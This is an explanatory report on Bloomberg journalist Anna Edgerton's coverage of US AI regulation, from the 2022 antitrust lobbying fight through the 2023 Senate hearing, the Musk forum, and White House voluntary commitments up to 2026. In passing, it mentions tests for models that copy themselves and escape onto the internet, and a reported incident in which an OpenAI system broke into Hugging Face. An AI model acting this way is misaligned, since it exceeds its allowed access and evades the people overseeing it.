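# Anna Edgerton's Bloomberg Reporting on AI Regulation in Congress

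## Who is Anna Edgerton, and what has she covered?

Anna Edgerton is a Bloomberg News journalist who covered technology policy and lobbying in Washington from April 2021 and had become the agency's Seattle bureau chief by September 2023. Her 2023 articles describe how Washington first responded to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. She writes news, not opinion, so the views in those articles are those of the people she quotes.

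Much of what those politicians and executives proposed never became law. As of June 2025, Congress had enacted no law giving the government broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Edgerton's reporting is therefore much more useful as evidence of what they wanted at the time than as a guide to the rules now in force.

### From Brasília to the technology beat

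Edgerton's background is in politics. She joined Bloomberg in January 2013 after working at the Miami Herald and as a reporter and translator in Brazil and Argentina, according to *Edgerton to cover tech and lobbying for Bloomberg News* (Roush, 2021), a notice on a business journalism website. She first covered Brazilian politics and economics from Brasília. She then moved to Congress, where she followed the congressional leadership and large bills on taxes, health care and immigration, according to *Anna Edgerton*, a profile by AS/COA, an organisation that works on Latin America. She had also been a deputy editor on the Congress team by April 2021, when she began covering technology and lobbying.

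Her next two moves are harder to date. Talking Biz News reported in an undated notice that she had become a national security reporter and was still covering technology policy. Two March 2023 articles about TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app that the government was threatening to ban, fit that combination well. A second undated notice from Talking Biz News announced her appointment in Seattle. She held that post by 19 September 2023, when she discussed AI rules with Suzan DelBene, a member of the House from Washington state, in the KUOW radio interview *What are federal lawmakers considering as they work to regulate AI?* (2023). Six days earlier, Bloomberg still gave her location as Washington, DC, so either she had only just moved or she had gone back to cover the Senate's meeting on AI that week.

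### Hearings, forums, bills and orders

Readers of her articles need to distinguish four things, because they differ in legal force and in how thoroughly an outsider can check a report about them.

A bill is a proposed law. A committee usually examines it first, and its members can amend it and vote on it in a session called a markup. Committee approval only makes the bill eligible for a vote by the full chamber. The House and the Senate must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic a minority uses to block a vote. The Senate majority leader largely decides which bills reach the floor. A bill that has not passed when the two-year Congress ends expires, and its sponsors have to start again.

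At committee hearings, members of Congress question witnesses on the record and normally in public, so anyone can compare a news report with what the witnesses said. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, Hendrix (2023) published the exchanges the same day in *Transcript*. The AI Insight Forums, which Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held in late 2023, brought senators together with invited guests behind closed doors, so reporters had to rely on what participants told them afterwards. In her article on the September forum, Edgerton cites an unnamed "person in the room" as her source for several of Elon Musk's remarks.

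An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, which makes it fast. But a president can order only what the Constitution or existing laws allow, and a successor can revoke it with a signature.

### The $95 million article

Before Congress turned to AI, the technology bill that had come closest to passing was about antitrust, the law against abuses of market power. *Big tech spent $95 million* (Edgerton and Birnbaum, September 2022) described how time to pass the bill was running out.

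The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have barred the largest internet platforms from favouring their own products over those of competitors who depend on the platforms to reach customers. Google might have had to change how it presents Google Maps, Apple how it displays Apple Music on the iPhone, and Amazon how prominently it shows its Amazon Basics goods. *Lobby, Donate, Hire, Repeat*, a report by the campaign group Public Citizen, also lists Meta, Microsoft and TikTok as covered. Federal antitrust agencies could have imposed civil penalties on companies that broke the rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech spent $95 million against Klobuchar anti-Big Tech antitrust bill* (2022).

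Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, sponsored the bill. It had 13 co-sponsors in the Senate, and the judiciary committees of both chambers had approved it. In June, according to Axios' *Antitrust bill's progress sparks tech lobbying splurge* (2022), Klobuchar and Grassley were still hoping for a Senate vote that summer, but the vote did not happen. Schumer told donors in July that the bill didn't have enough votes, and by September the Senate had to fund the government and midterm elections were approaching.

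Edgerton and Birnbaum spoke to nearly two dozen supporters and critics of the bill, including lobbyists, policy experts and congressional aides. Their sources disagreed about whether holding a vote would itself produce enough support to pass the bill. Klobuchar told them she was confident it would pass if it reached the floor, and Luther Lowe of Yelp, which had long fought Google, thought undecided senators would vote yes once they had to choose in public. Matt Schruers, head of a trade association for the big technology companies, countered that with enough votes "it wouldn't be a bill, it would be a law". Michael Petricone of another trade group predicted that it would never reach the floor because voters did not care about technology regulation.

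The companies argued that the bill would weaken privacy, threaten national security and make popular products worse. Some Democrats worried that it would make it harder for platforms to remove harmful posts, and two of them, Brian Schatz and Ron Wyden, promised their support only if Klobuchar changed the text.

The figure in the headline needs more careful reading than it usually got. Edgerton and Birnbaum reported that Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since 2021 as they sought to derail the bill. They did not break the sum down by company or explain how they had calculated it. It probably comes from the quarterly reports that organisations must file on their lobbying expenses, which list the issues and bills lobbyists worked on but not how much was spent on each.

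The $95 million is probably what the companies and their associations spent on all federal lobbying while they were fighting this bill. They presumably spent a good deal less on lobbying against the bill itself. The Washington Times (2022) put Amazon's lobbying in 2021 at more than $19.3 million, up from $17.86 million in 2020, and Facebook's at about $20 million. Those two companies alone would account for about two fifths of the total in one year, and both had lobbied on a wide range of matters, including taxation and China. The total may also include months before the sponsors introduced the bill in 2021.

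The figure is too low as a measure of the whole campaign, however, because it leaves out advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *How big tech defeated the biggest antitrust push in decades* (2022) reports that by December the companies had spent $130 million on advertisements, many of them in states with close Senate races. It also reports that they spent more than $100 million on lobbying over two years and donated more than $5 million to politicians. Smaller technology companies and consumer groups, on the other side, spent $2 million on advertisements.

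Petricone turned out to be right. Schumer never called a vote, and in December 2022 congressional leaders left the bill out of the year-end spending package, the last chance to pass it before the Congress ended. They included three narrower antitrust measures, which gave more money and resources to the agencies that enforce existing law. Klobuchar had blamed an "incredible onslaught of money" for slowing her down. The Los Angeles Times, drawing on 45 interviews, agreed that the lobbying was enormous but also found other causes, including Schumer's inaction, personal animosity among lawmakers and a sponsor some colleagues thought inflexible. Klobuchar's office replied that it had made more than 150 changes to the text.

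The deadlock over online speech may have mattered as much as the money. Four Democratic senators wanted new language to protect the removal of harmful posts, and Republicans would have abandoned the bill if Klobuchar had accepted it. Lobbying contributed to that dispute, since some of the academics who warned about content removal had received funding from Google. But the two parties also wanted different things from the platforms, and it is hard to say whether less lobbying would have changed the result. Because there was no vote, nobody can test Klobuchar's claim that she had a majority.

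Edgerton had therefore seen a bipartisan bill die without reaching the Senate floor, even though it had cleared committee 16 to 6. The bill died a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and some of the same people then took charge of the AI debate. Schumer convened the forums. Kevin McCarthy, who had publicly opposed the antitrust push, was Speaker of the House when Musk came to Washington to talk about AI, and met privately with him that day.

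Fortune (2026) found that the big technology companies' lobbying spending had nearly doubled since 2020, and that Meta spent $7.1 million in the first three months of 2026. That is roughly 40 percent above Meta's quarterly average for 2021. An analysis by Bloomberg Government put Washington lobbyists' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in a single year. That figure is not directly comparable to Edgerton and Birnbaum's $95 million, because it counts work on one subject for every client, whereas they counted a handful of companies and their associations. Other reporters produced both of these later counts.

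### Her articles on AI policy, and how to recognise them

Edgerton is named as one of the reporters on two Bloomberg articles about AI policy from 2023. *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (Bloomberg Government, 2023) covers the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House. *Musk Calls for AI ‘Regulatory Structure,’ Warns Congress of Risk* (Edgerton and Wasson, 2023) covers the first of Schumer's forums. Fortune published a second version of the forum article as *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023).

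| Date | Subject | Co-author | Where her name appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Companies' commitments to the White House | Justin Sink | Contact line, Bloomberg Government |
| 13 September 2023 | Senate forum | Erik Wasson | Contact line, Bloomberg Law |
| 13 September 2023 | Senate forum, Fortune's version | None | Byline, Fortune |

The list is short partly because Bloomberg's subscription services for lawyers and government staff, Bloomberg Law and Bloomberg Government, often print reporters' names only at the foot of an article, with their email addresses. Someone without a subscription may see only a few paragraphs and a request to log in, with no names. That happens with Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023), a report on the Altman hearing, and with Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Meta, Others to Unveil AI Safeguards Amid Biden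 Push* (2023), which appeared a few hours before her article on the White House event. She may have worked on either. An article counts as hers here only if a byline or contact line names her, so the true number is probably higher.

Syndication, the republication of an agency's articles by other outlets, adds a second difficulty. The outlet that buys an article can write a new headline, shorten the text and decide how to credit it. In September 2022, the headline of Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s $95 Million Spending Spree* (2022) described the antitrust bill as "on Brink of Defeat". Fortune credited both Edgerton and Birnbaum but said the companies had spent the money "trying to kill" the bill, a stronger claim than the reporting supports. In Hong Kong, the South China Morning Post ran the same text as *Big Tech’s US$95 million lobbying spree could defeat US antitrust bill* and credited only "Bloomberg".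 The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group whose head Edgerton and Birnbaum had quoted, posted four paragraphs on its website, keeping its head's remarks and leaving out everyone who opposed the bill.

Her AI articles went through the same process. Transport Topics, a freight industry publication, ran the July 2023 report as *Amazon, Six Other Companies Commit to AI Safeguards*, a headline that no longer mentioned the president. Fortune's version of the forum article carries only her name, while Bloomberg Law's also names Wasson. Fortune probably used an early draft from before Wasson joined, since its version is stamped 2:00 p.m. Washington time, Bloomberg Law's is stamped 4:16 p.m., and the two open with different sentences. Anyone who quotes these articles should check which version they have and should not count two versions as independent reports.

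AI was never the main part of her work. The first page of Fortune's *Anna Edgerton*, a list of her articles that the magazine has republished, shows 15 from June 2019 to December 2025, and only the forum article concerns AI policy. Two are about TikTok, and about half are about antitrust, including one on Apple's warning to senators in January 2022 that the new rules would harm privacy on the iPhone and one in March 2024 on the Justice Department's coming lawsuit against Apple. Fortune republishes only some of Bloomberg's articles, so gaps in its list prove little, but the later entries match her move west. In February 2024 she co-wrote an article on Jeff Bezos's sale of Amazon shares after he left Seattle for Miami, and the most recent article, written with Casey Murray in December 2025, is about a proposed tax on millionaires in Washington state.

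## What did she report from Congress about AI?

Edgerton reported on two Senate events about AI in 2023: a public hearing with Sam Altman in May and a closed forum with Elon Musk and others in September. The quotations in her hearing article are close to the transcript, but she and her co-author made the senators and witnesses sound more united than they were. Her account of Musk's remarks at the forum depends on one unnamed person, and she probably misread one of his phrases. The hearing article also included a forecast, correct so far, that Congress would probably not move fast enough to set rules for AI.

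### The Altman hearing

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The other two witnesses were IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI systems. Edgerton and Oma Seddiq summarised the session by subject in Bloomberg's *An AI CEO went to Washington and asked for rules*. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, ran the article with both names at the foot, so it is a third AI policy article from 2023 that is certainly hers.

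They wrote that senators received Altman more warmly than they had Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg or TikTok's Shou Zi Chew. The transcript Hendrix published supports this. Dick Durbin of Illinois said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate for regulation. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

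Kennedy had asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke the licence and enforce safety standards. Edgerton and Seddiq quoted this accurately. They also reported a comparison by Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who said nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a regulator. Altman agreed that the same should apply to AI.

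They left out the other two parts of Altman's answer. He wanted models to have to pass a set of tests for dangerous abilities before release, such as the ability to copy themselves and escape onto the internet. He also wanted audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

They also did not report how narrow Altman meant the licence to be, so someone who read only the Bloomberg article could easily have thought he wanted ChatGPT to need one. He told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that the licence was for the much more powerful systems he expected later, not for what models could do at the time. When Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked where the line should fall, Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing that went into a model, but he preferred a test of what the model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Small companies and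 open-source developers would mostly stay below the line.

Senators also disagreed about the agency more than Edgerton and Seddiq suggested when they wrote that others had echoed Graham. Peter Welch of Vermont did echo him, saying Congress absolutely had to have an agency. But Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and preferred to let people who had been harmed sue the companies. Blumenthal warned that the companies would "run circles" around any number of new agencies that lacked money and scientists.

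IBM disagreed with OpenAI as well. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI, building on existing agencies, and when Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she said "I don't think so". She later softened this, telling Cory Booker of New Jersey that she could imagine the need for a specialised agency. Edgerton and Seddiq quoted her only on transparency. Bloomberg Government's separate report opened with both companies asking for heavier regulation, which was true but did not mention their disagreement.

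### Checking the quotations

Hendrix warned readers that his transcript was rushed and that they should check quotations against the video, so small differences in wording prove little.

| Subject | Edgerton and Seddiq's account | The transcript published by Hendrix |
|---|---|---|
| Fake images | AI will warp reality as Photoshop did, "but on steroids" | Photoshop fooled people for a while, then they quickly learned to be wary; AI will be like that, "but on steroids" |
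| Talking to a machine | Montgomery: consumers should know "whether" they can turn to a real person | Consumers should know "that" they can |
| Training data | Altman and Montgomery agreed that people should be able to withhold their data | Altman said so; Montgomery said IBM filters out personal information |
| A song in the style of Garth Brooks | Marsha Blackburn's office requested it, and the result astounded her | Blackburn said she requested it herself and called the result "interesting" |

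A more serious problem is that Edgerton and Seddiq wrote that disruption to the labour market was one of Altman's greatest fears, when it was Blumenthal who had called job losses his biggest nightmare. Blumenthal then asked Altman for his. Altman replied that the effects on jobs were hard to predict and that he was very optimistic about future jobs, though government would have to soften the impact. Marcus pointed out that Altman had not answered the question and that his worst fear was probably not employment. Altman said only then that he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". The article uses this line elsewhere but leaves out the exchange that led to it.

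The article's quotations about elections are close to the transcript but lack context. Amy Klobuchar had said that ChatGPT, when asked for a tweet about queues at a Minnesota polling place, made up another address for voters to go to. Altman said he was quite concerned about elections, then added that "this is not social media". He meant that people use ChatGPT on their own, and that the text they produce reaches others through other services. In the article, the quotation reads more like a warning that AI is worse than social media.

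They also reported that Altman pledged to work with artists. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had asked him to commit that OpenAI would not train its models on songwriters' copyrighted work without their consent, but he did not make that commitment. He said that Jukebox, the OpenAI music generator she was worried about, was a research release that few people used.

### Marcus, and the question of a pause

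The article does not mention Marcus, though he was one of three witnesses and spoke at length. He proposed a safety review before any company released a system to about 100 million people, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. He also wanted a monitoring agency that could recall products already in use, and public money for research into trustworthy AI. When Welch asked about the dangers of an agency, Marcus named regulatory capture, in which rules are so burdensome that only the largest companies can comply. This was an obvious objection to the licensing plan, which one of those companies had proposed.

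Leaving out Marcus also distorts the article's passage on pausing AI development. Edgerton and Seddiq wrote that senators and witnesses thought it unwise to pause while China pressed ahead. Marcus had signed the open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He told Hawley that he had signed it in spirit and cared more about holding back mass deployment until developers could show their systems were safe. Altman opposed a halt of fixed length but expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to stop. Hawley seemed rather sympathetic to a pause and suggested that it might help in developing safety standards. Blumenthal, however, argued that foreign rivals would not wait.

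A summary of a long hearing has to leave a lot out, and the senators focused mostly on Altman. But Marcus's testimony was probably the worst to omit, because he was the only witness who did not work for a company selling AI.

The claim that this was the Senate's "first major hearing" on AI is also doubtful. Ted Cruz chaired a Senate hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" in November 2016, at which OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman testified. The Senate Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on AI's risks in March 2023 and another, on AI in government, the same day Altman appeared. When Blumenthal called his hearing "only the first", he meant the first in his own subcommittee's series. "First major hearing" is fair if it means the first to draw wide public attention after ChatGPT's release.

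### Musk behind closed doors

Four months later, on 13 September 2023, Schumer held the first AI Insight Forum. More than 20 leaders from technology companies and civil society groups, including Altman and Zuckerberg, attended. Edgerton reported that Musk called AI a double-edged sword and told senators to worry about what he called deeper AI rather than self-driving cars. He was especially concerned about data centres big enough to see from space, with a level of intelligence that is hard to comprehend now. He also said he had raised the risks with senior officials in China.

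All of this came from her one unnamed source, but the general message is easy to confirm. Musk told reporters as he left that AI posed a risk to civilisation and that the industry needed a referee. Schumer said everyone raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. Musk had also talked publicly that summer about discussing AI risk with Chinese leaders. The remarks about self-driving cars and giant data centres are harder to check.

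Musk's comment to senators about cars matters because he runs Tesla, which sells driver-assistance software that federal safety regulators were investigating at the time. Edgerton identified him as Tesla's chief executive but did not point out that he was advising senators to turn their attention away from his own product.

She added that "deep AI" apparently referred to deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks on data. This is probably wrong. Tesla's driving software is built on deep learning, so on her reading Musk would have been contrasting self-driving cars with the technology they use. He mentioned deep AI alongside superintelligence and spoke of machines far beyond present ones, so he more likely meant AI with much greater and more general abilities. Edgerton did present this explanation as her own inference, and she may have had only a few words from her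 source.

Several senators objected to the closed format. Hawley stayed away and asked why Congress would take advice from the biggest monopolists in the world and then shut the public out. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts complained that billionaires were lobbying senators in private without having to answer questions. Schumer defended the format, saying that people speak more frankly without cameras and that committees would keep holding public hearings.

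He had a point about frankness, since other attendees described disagreement in the room, including opposition to licensing from IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna. But readers of Edgerton's article cannot tell whether her source worked for a senator, a company or a campaign group.

### Did Congress move fast enough?

In their article on the hearing, Edgerton and Seddiq wrote that there was a "recognition" in the room that Congress would probably be too slow to protect consumers. They didn't attribute this forecast to anyone by name, but the senators were making it themselves. Durbin said the Senate had been created to slow things down, and Welch thought it impossible for Congress to keep up with technology.

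Schumer's forums led to a road map, which he and three other senators published in May 2024. They recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left committees to write the rules, but did not propose a licensing agency. That summer the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill on AI research and accountability from Klobuchar and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, but it expired without a floor vote.

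Congress did pass one narrow protection, the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, which are AI-made images or recordings of events that never happened. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

In its clearest vote on AI, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws from a large budget bill. House Republicans had put the ban in the bill. Blackburn, whose state had passed a law to protect singers from AI imitations of their voices, proposed the amendment to remove it after deciding that a compromise she had negotiated with Cruz would leave artists and children exposed. The vote kept state laws in force but created no federal rules. By June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori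 Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had drafted a House bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In the Senate, Thune had become majority leader and was working with Klobuchar on a new bill. On 30 July 2026, Klobuchar promised to advance it "immediately" after the August recess, according to Whitford (2026) in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce it the following week. Six days later, the window to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. By 29 September, the talks had stalled and it was unclear whether there would be a bipartisan bill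 before the election, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The senators do not appear to have introduced one since.

Congress was slow, but leaders in Washington also disagreed by then about whether it should act at all. Thune said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*, 2026). President Trump called the issue a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

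Several of Altman's questioners from 2023 were by now promoting their own bills. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on theirs, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Kennedy was about to introduce one requiring a "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. None of these had a vote scheduled when *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described them.

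The midterms in November 2026 improved the prospects for legislation. Democrats won both chambers and take control in January 2027, and their senators are already debating how to set rules quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to Schumer and his challenger for majority leader, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, that the Senate "is acting too slowly" on AI. He proposed a select committee and suggested that the Senate consider banning AI systems that improve themselves. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint House-Senate committee and bipartisan bills on safety and national security. He also wants the full Senate to consider the antitrust bill whose failure Edgerton covered in 2022.

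Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill they pass. A law in 2027 looks much more likely than it did in September, but it would probably still need bipartisan support.

### What became of the licensing agency

Congress never created it. In September 2023, a few days before the forum, Hawley and Blumenthal outlined a law under which an independent body would license the most advanced models. Their current bill would instead have the Energy Department run a programme to test advanced AI and assess risks such as loss of control, according to Roll Call. Altman also changed his position, telling the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be disastrous.

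The closest thing to his original proposal is the draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan relays Reuters reporting based on unnamed aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The senators had not published any text.

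This is weaker than a licence, because under the draft as described a developer could presumably go ahead unless the government stepped in, rather than having to wait for permission. Developers would also owe a "duty of care", meaning they would have to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm, and the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Montgomery had argued for something similar in 2023, saying that companies' protection from lawsuits should depend on their taking reasonable care.

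Edgerton and Seddiq left out the parts of Altman's answer about testing and independent evaluation, which have lasted longer in Senate proposals than the agency he suggested. The draft bill would require developers of the most powerful models to assess and report serious risks, according to KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026), and Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to test the models. Hickenlooper and Van Hollen want independent outsiders to evaluate them. The senators have not agreed on who would run the government's tests.

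## What did she report about company promises, the White House and elections?

While Congress passed no broad AI law, the limits on AI companies came mostly from their own promises, presidential orders and social media platforms' own rules. In July 2023, Edgerton wrote about the companies' promises and was frank about how little they required. Her January 2024 article about the platforms included a warning that deepfakes could disrupt an election day. Nothing on that scale happened in 2024, though a fake recording of President Biden's voice reached New Hampshire voters at about the time she was writing.

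### Seven companies at the White House

On 21 July 2023, executives from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection AI joined Biden at the White House. Edgerton and Justin Sink reported for Bloomberg Government that the companies had agreed to test new AI systems internally and externally before release, with outside teams looking for security flaws, discriminatory tendencies and risks to privacy or safety. The companies also promised to report vulnerabilities and to share information with governments, universities and civil society groups.

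Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete". He also said they were only a first step, and that AI would require new laws and oversight.

Edgerton and Sink explained the package's limits, starting with the fact that it formalised and expanded some measures the big AI companies were already taking. Companies did not need outside approval before releasing a system, and they had to report any bias or possible misuse they found but not eliminate it. Edgerton and Sink also wrote, in their own voice, that oversight was already lagging behind the technology. Even the European Union, whose AI Act was far ahead of anything in Congress, expected to rely on voluntary promises until the law took effect.

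They attributed the commitments to months of "behind-the-scenes lobbying" but did not say who had lobbied whom. They described only one meeting, in May, when Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris warned many of the same executives that industry was responsible for making its products safe. That suggests the White House was pressing the companies. The companies presumably objected to the wording.

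The article does not mention the promise on the White House's list to develop watermarks or other ways of telling people that AI had made a picture or recording. This was the commitment most relevant to elections, which Edgerton wrote about six months later.

Everyone the article quotes worked for the White House or one of the companies. Meta's Nick Clegg called the commitments an "important first step" and a model for other governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went furthest, saying his company also supported a licensing regime for the most powerful models, a national registry of high-risk systems, and "know-your-customer" rules, which generally require sellers to check who their customers are. Altman had proposed the licensing regime to the Senate in May.

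### Could anyone enforce the promises?

Other outlets quoted critics. Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* quoted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who said there were "no teeth here" and that the government should regulate companies rather than compromise with them. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, said the companies wanted to help write the test used to grade them.

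The White House hardly disputed the facts. Its chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and other officials told Bloomberg that they would struggle to keep pace without a law that set stricter rules and paid for regulators. They defended the promises by saying that companies could act on them immediately, while the president prepared executive action and worked with Congress. So the disagreement was about whether binding rules would follow. Biden did issue an executive order, but so far the critics have been right that Congress would not pass binding rules.

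The promises did have a little legal force, however. If a company breaks a public promise about its product, the Federal Trade Commission can accuse it of deceiving consumers. Bender and Nonnecke both pointed to the commission, which had opened an investigation into OpenAI that month, as an effective regulator in the absence of an AI law. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that they matched what the companies were telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Lawyers would have little reason to give that advice if breaking a promise carried no risk. But the vaguer the promise, the harder it is to prove that a company broke it, and Bender suspected that the 2023 wording was vague because the companies would not have agreed to anything firmer.

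Later events weakened another of her objections. She thought the companies' promises to study how AI systems use tools and whether they can copy themselves did not reflect "grounded thinking about actual risks". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that by September 2026 a series of AI hacking incidents had made safety concerns acute. In one of them, an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

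### Biden's order and Trump's

Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023. According to *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024), it required large AI developers and cloud providers to share safety test results with the government. This made part of the July promise about sharing information mandatory for models trained with more than a set amount of computing, the measure Altman had described to senators as the easiest. The order also directed agencies to work on watermarking and appoint chief AI officers, but it did not create a licence.

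Ted Cruz attacked the draft as "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures". Donald Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued.

Trump later accepted a weaker version of the same idea. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. The immediate cause was Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Anthropic had held Mythos back from the public because it could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals.

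The original draft gave the government up to 90 days, while technology companies had argued for 14. The White House then abruptly delayed the signing after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned him that the measure would slow innovation and help China. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety campaign group, welcomed the final order but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. OpenAI said within days that it would comply, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*.

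The government soon went well beyond a voluntary review. Later in June, the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk, according to Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*. Officials then pressed OpenAI to give only government-vetted partners early access to its GPT-5.6 models. Both restrictions had eased by 9 July. Legal experts doubted that the action against Anthropic would have survived a court challenge, because Congress did not write export controls for AI models that anyone can use over the internet.

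Smith told Nolan that officials had first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market and that the company had refused. He thought the government was right to act on an urgent risk, but complained that it had only one tool and that the result was "regulation without transparent or complete rules". As in 2023, he wanted written rules and wanted someone to assess the most advanced models before release, although Nolan does not quote him asking for licences again. He also had a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers might stop buying American AI if Washington could switch it off without notice.

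The rules for the voluntary review remained secret for months. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration finalised them in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it had not released them by 10 September. They were still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was unclear which models they covered, who had access to them, and whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. The 2026 arrangement was worse in this respect than the promises Edgerton and Sink had covered, which anyone could read.

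### A second set of promises

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House. The terms below come from *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) and from Duball.

| | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
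| Internal checks | Tests before release | Controls on what models can do, and a board committee to review reports on those controls |
| External checks | Outside teams look for flaws and risks | An independent auditor assesses whether the controls work |
| Enforcement | No specific mechanism | No mechanism announced |
| The president's view of new laws | Biden said they were needed | Trump opposes them |

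The independent auditor is an improvement, because it would judge how a company manages its models over time, not only how one model performs in a test. Otherwise the two accords are similar. Rugaber and colleagues noted, as Edgerton and Sink had in 2023, that the companies were already doing some of what they promised. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start", much as Clegg had called the earlier one a first step.

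The main difference is what the president expected to happen next. The text of the new accord says it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law, but Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the agreement "morally binding". He said he would appoint someone to oversee it and that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole effort. He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would catch people misusing AI. Duball pointed out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission.

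Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Pascal's objection is stronger than Bender's was in 2023, because by the time he made it, three years of promises had not led to a federal law.

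### Platforms and the 2024 election

Social media companies were also writing their own rules. Edgerton (2024) reported in *U.S. heads into post-truth election as platforms shun arbiter role* that they had become more reluctant to remove false content just as AI was making it easier to produce. The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington state, published the article on 28 January 2024 under her name alone. The phrase "post-truth" appears only in the headline, which the newspaper may have written.

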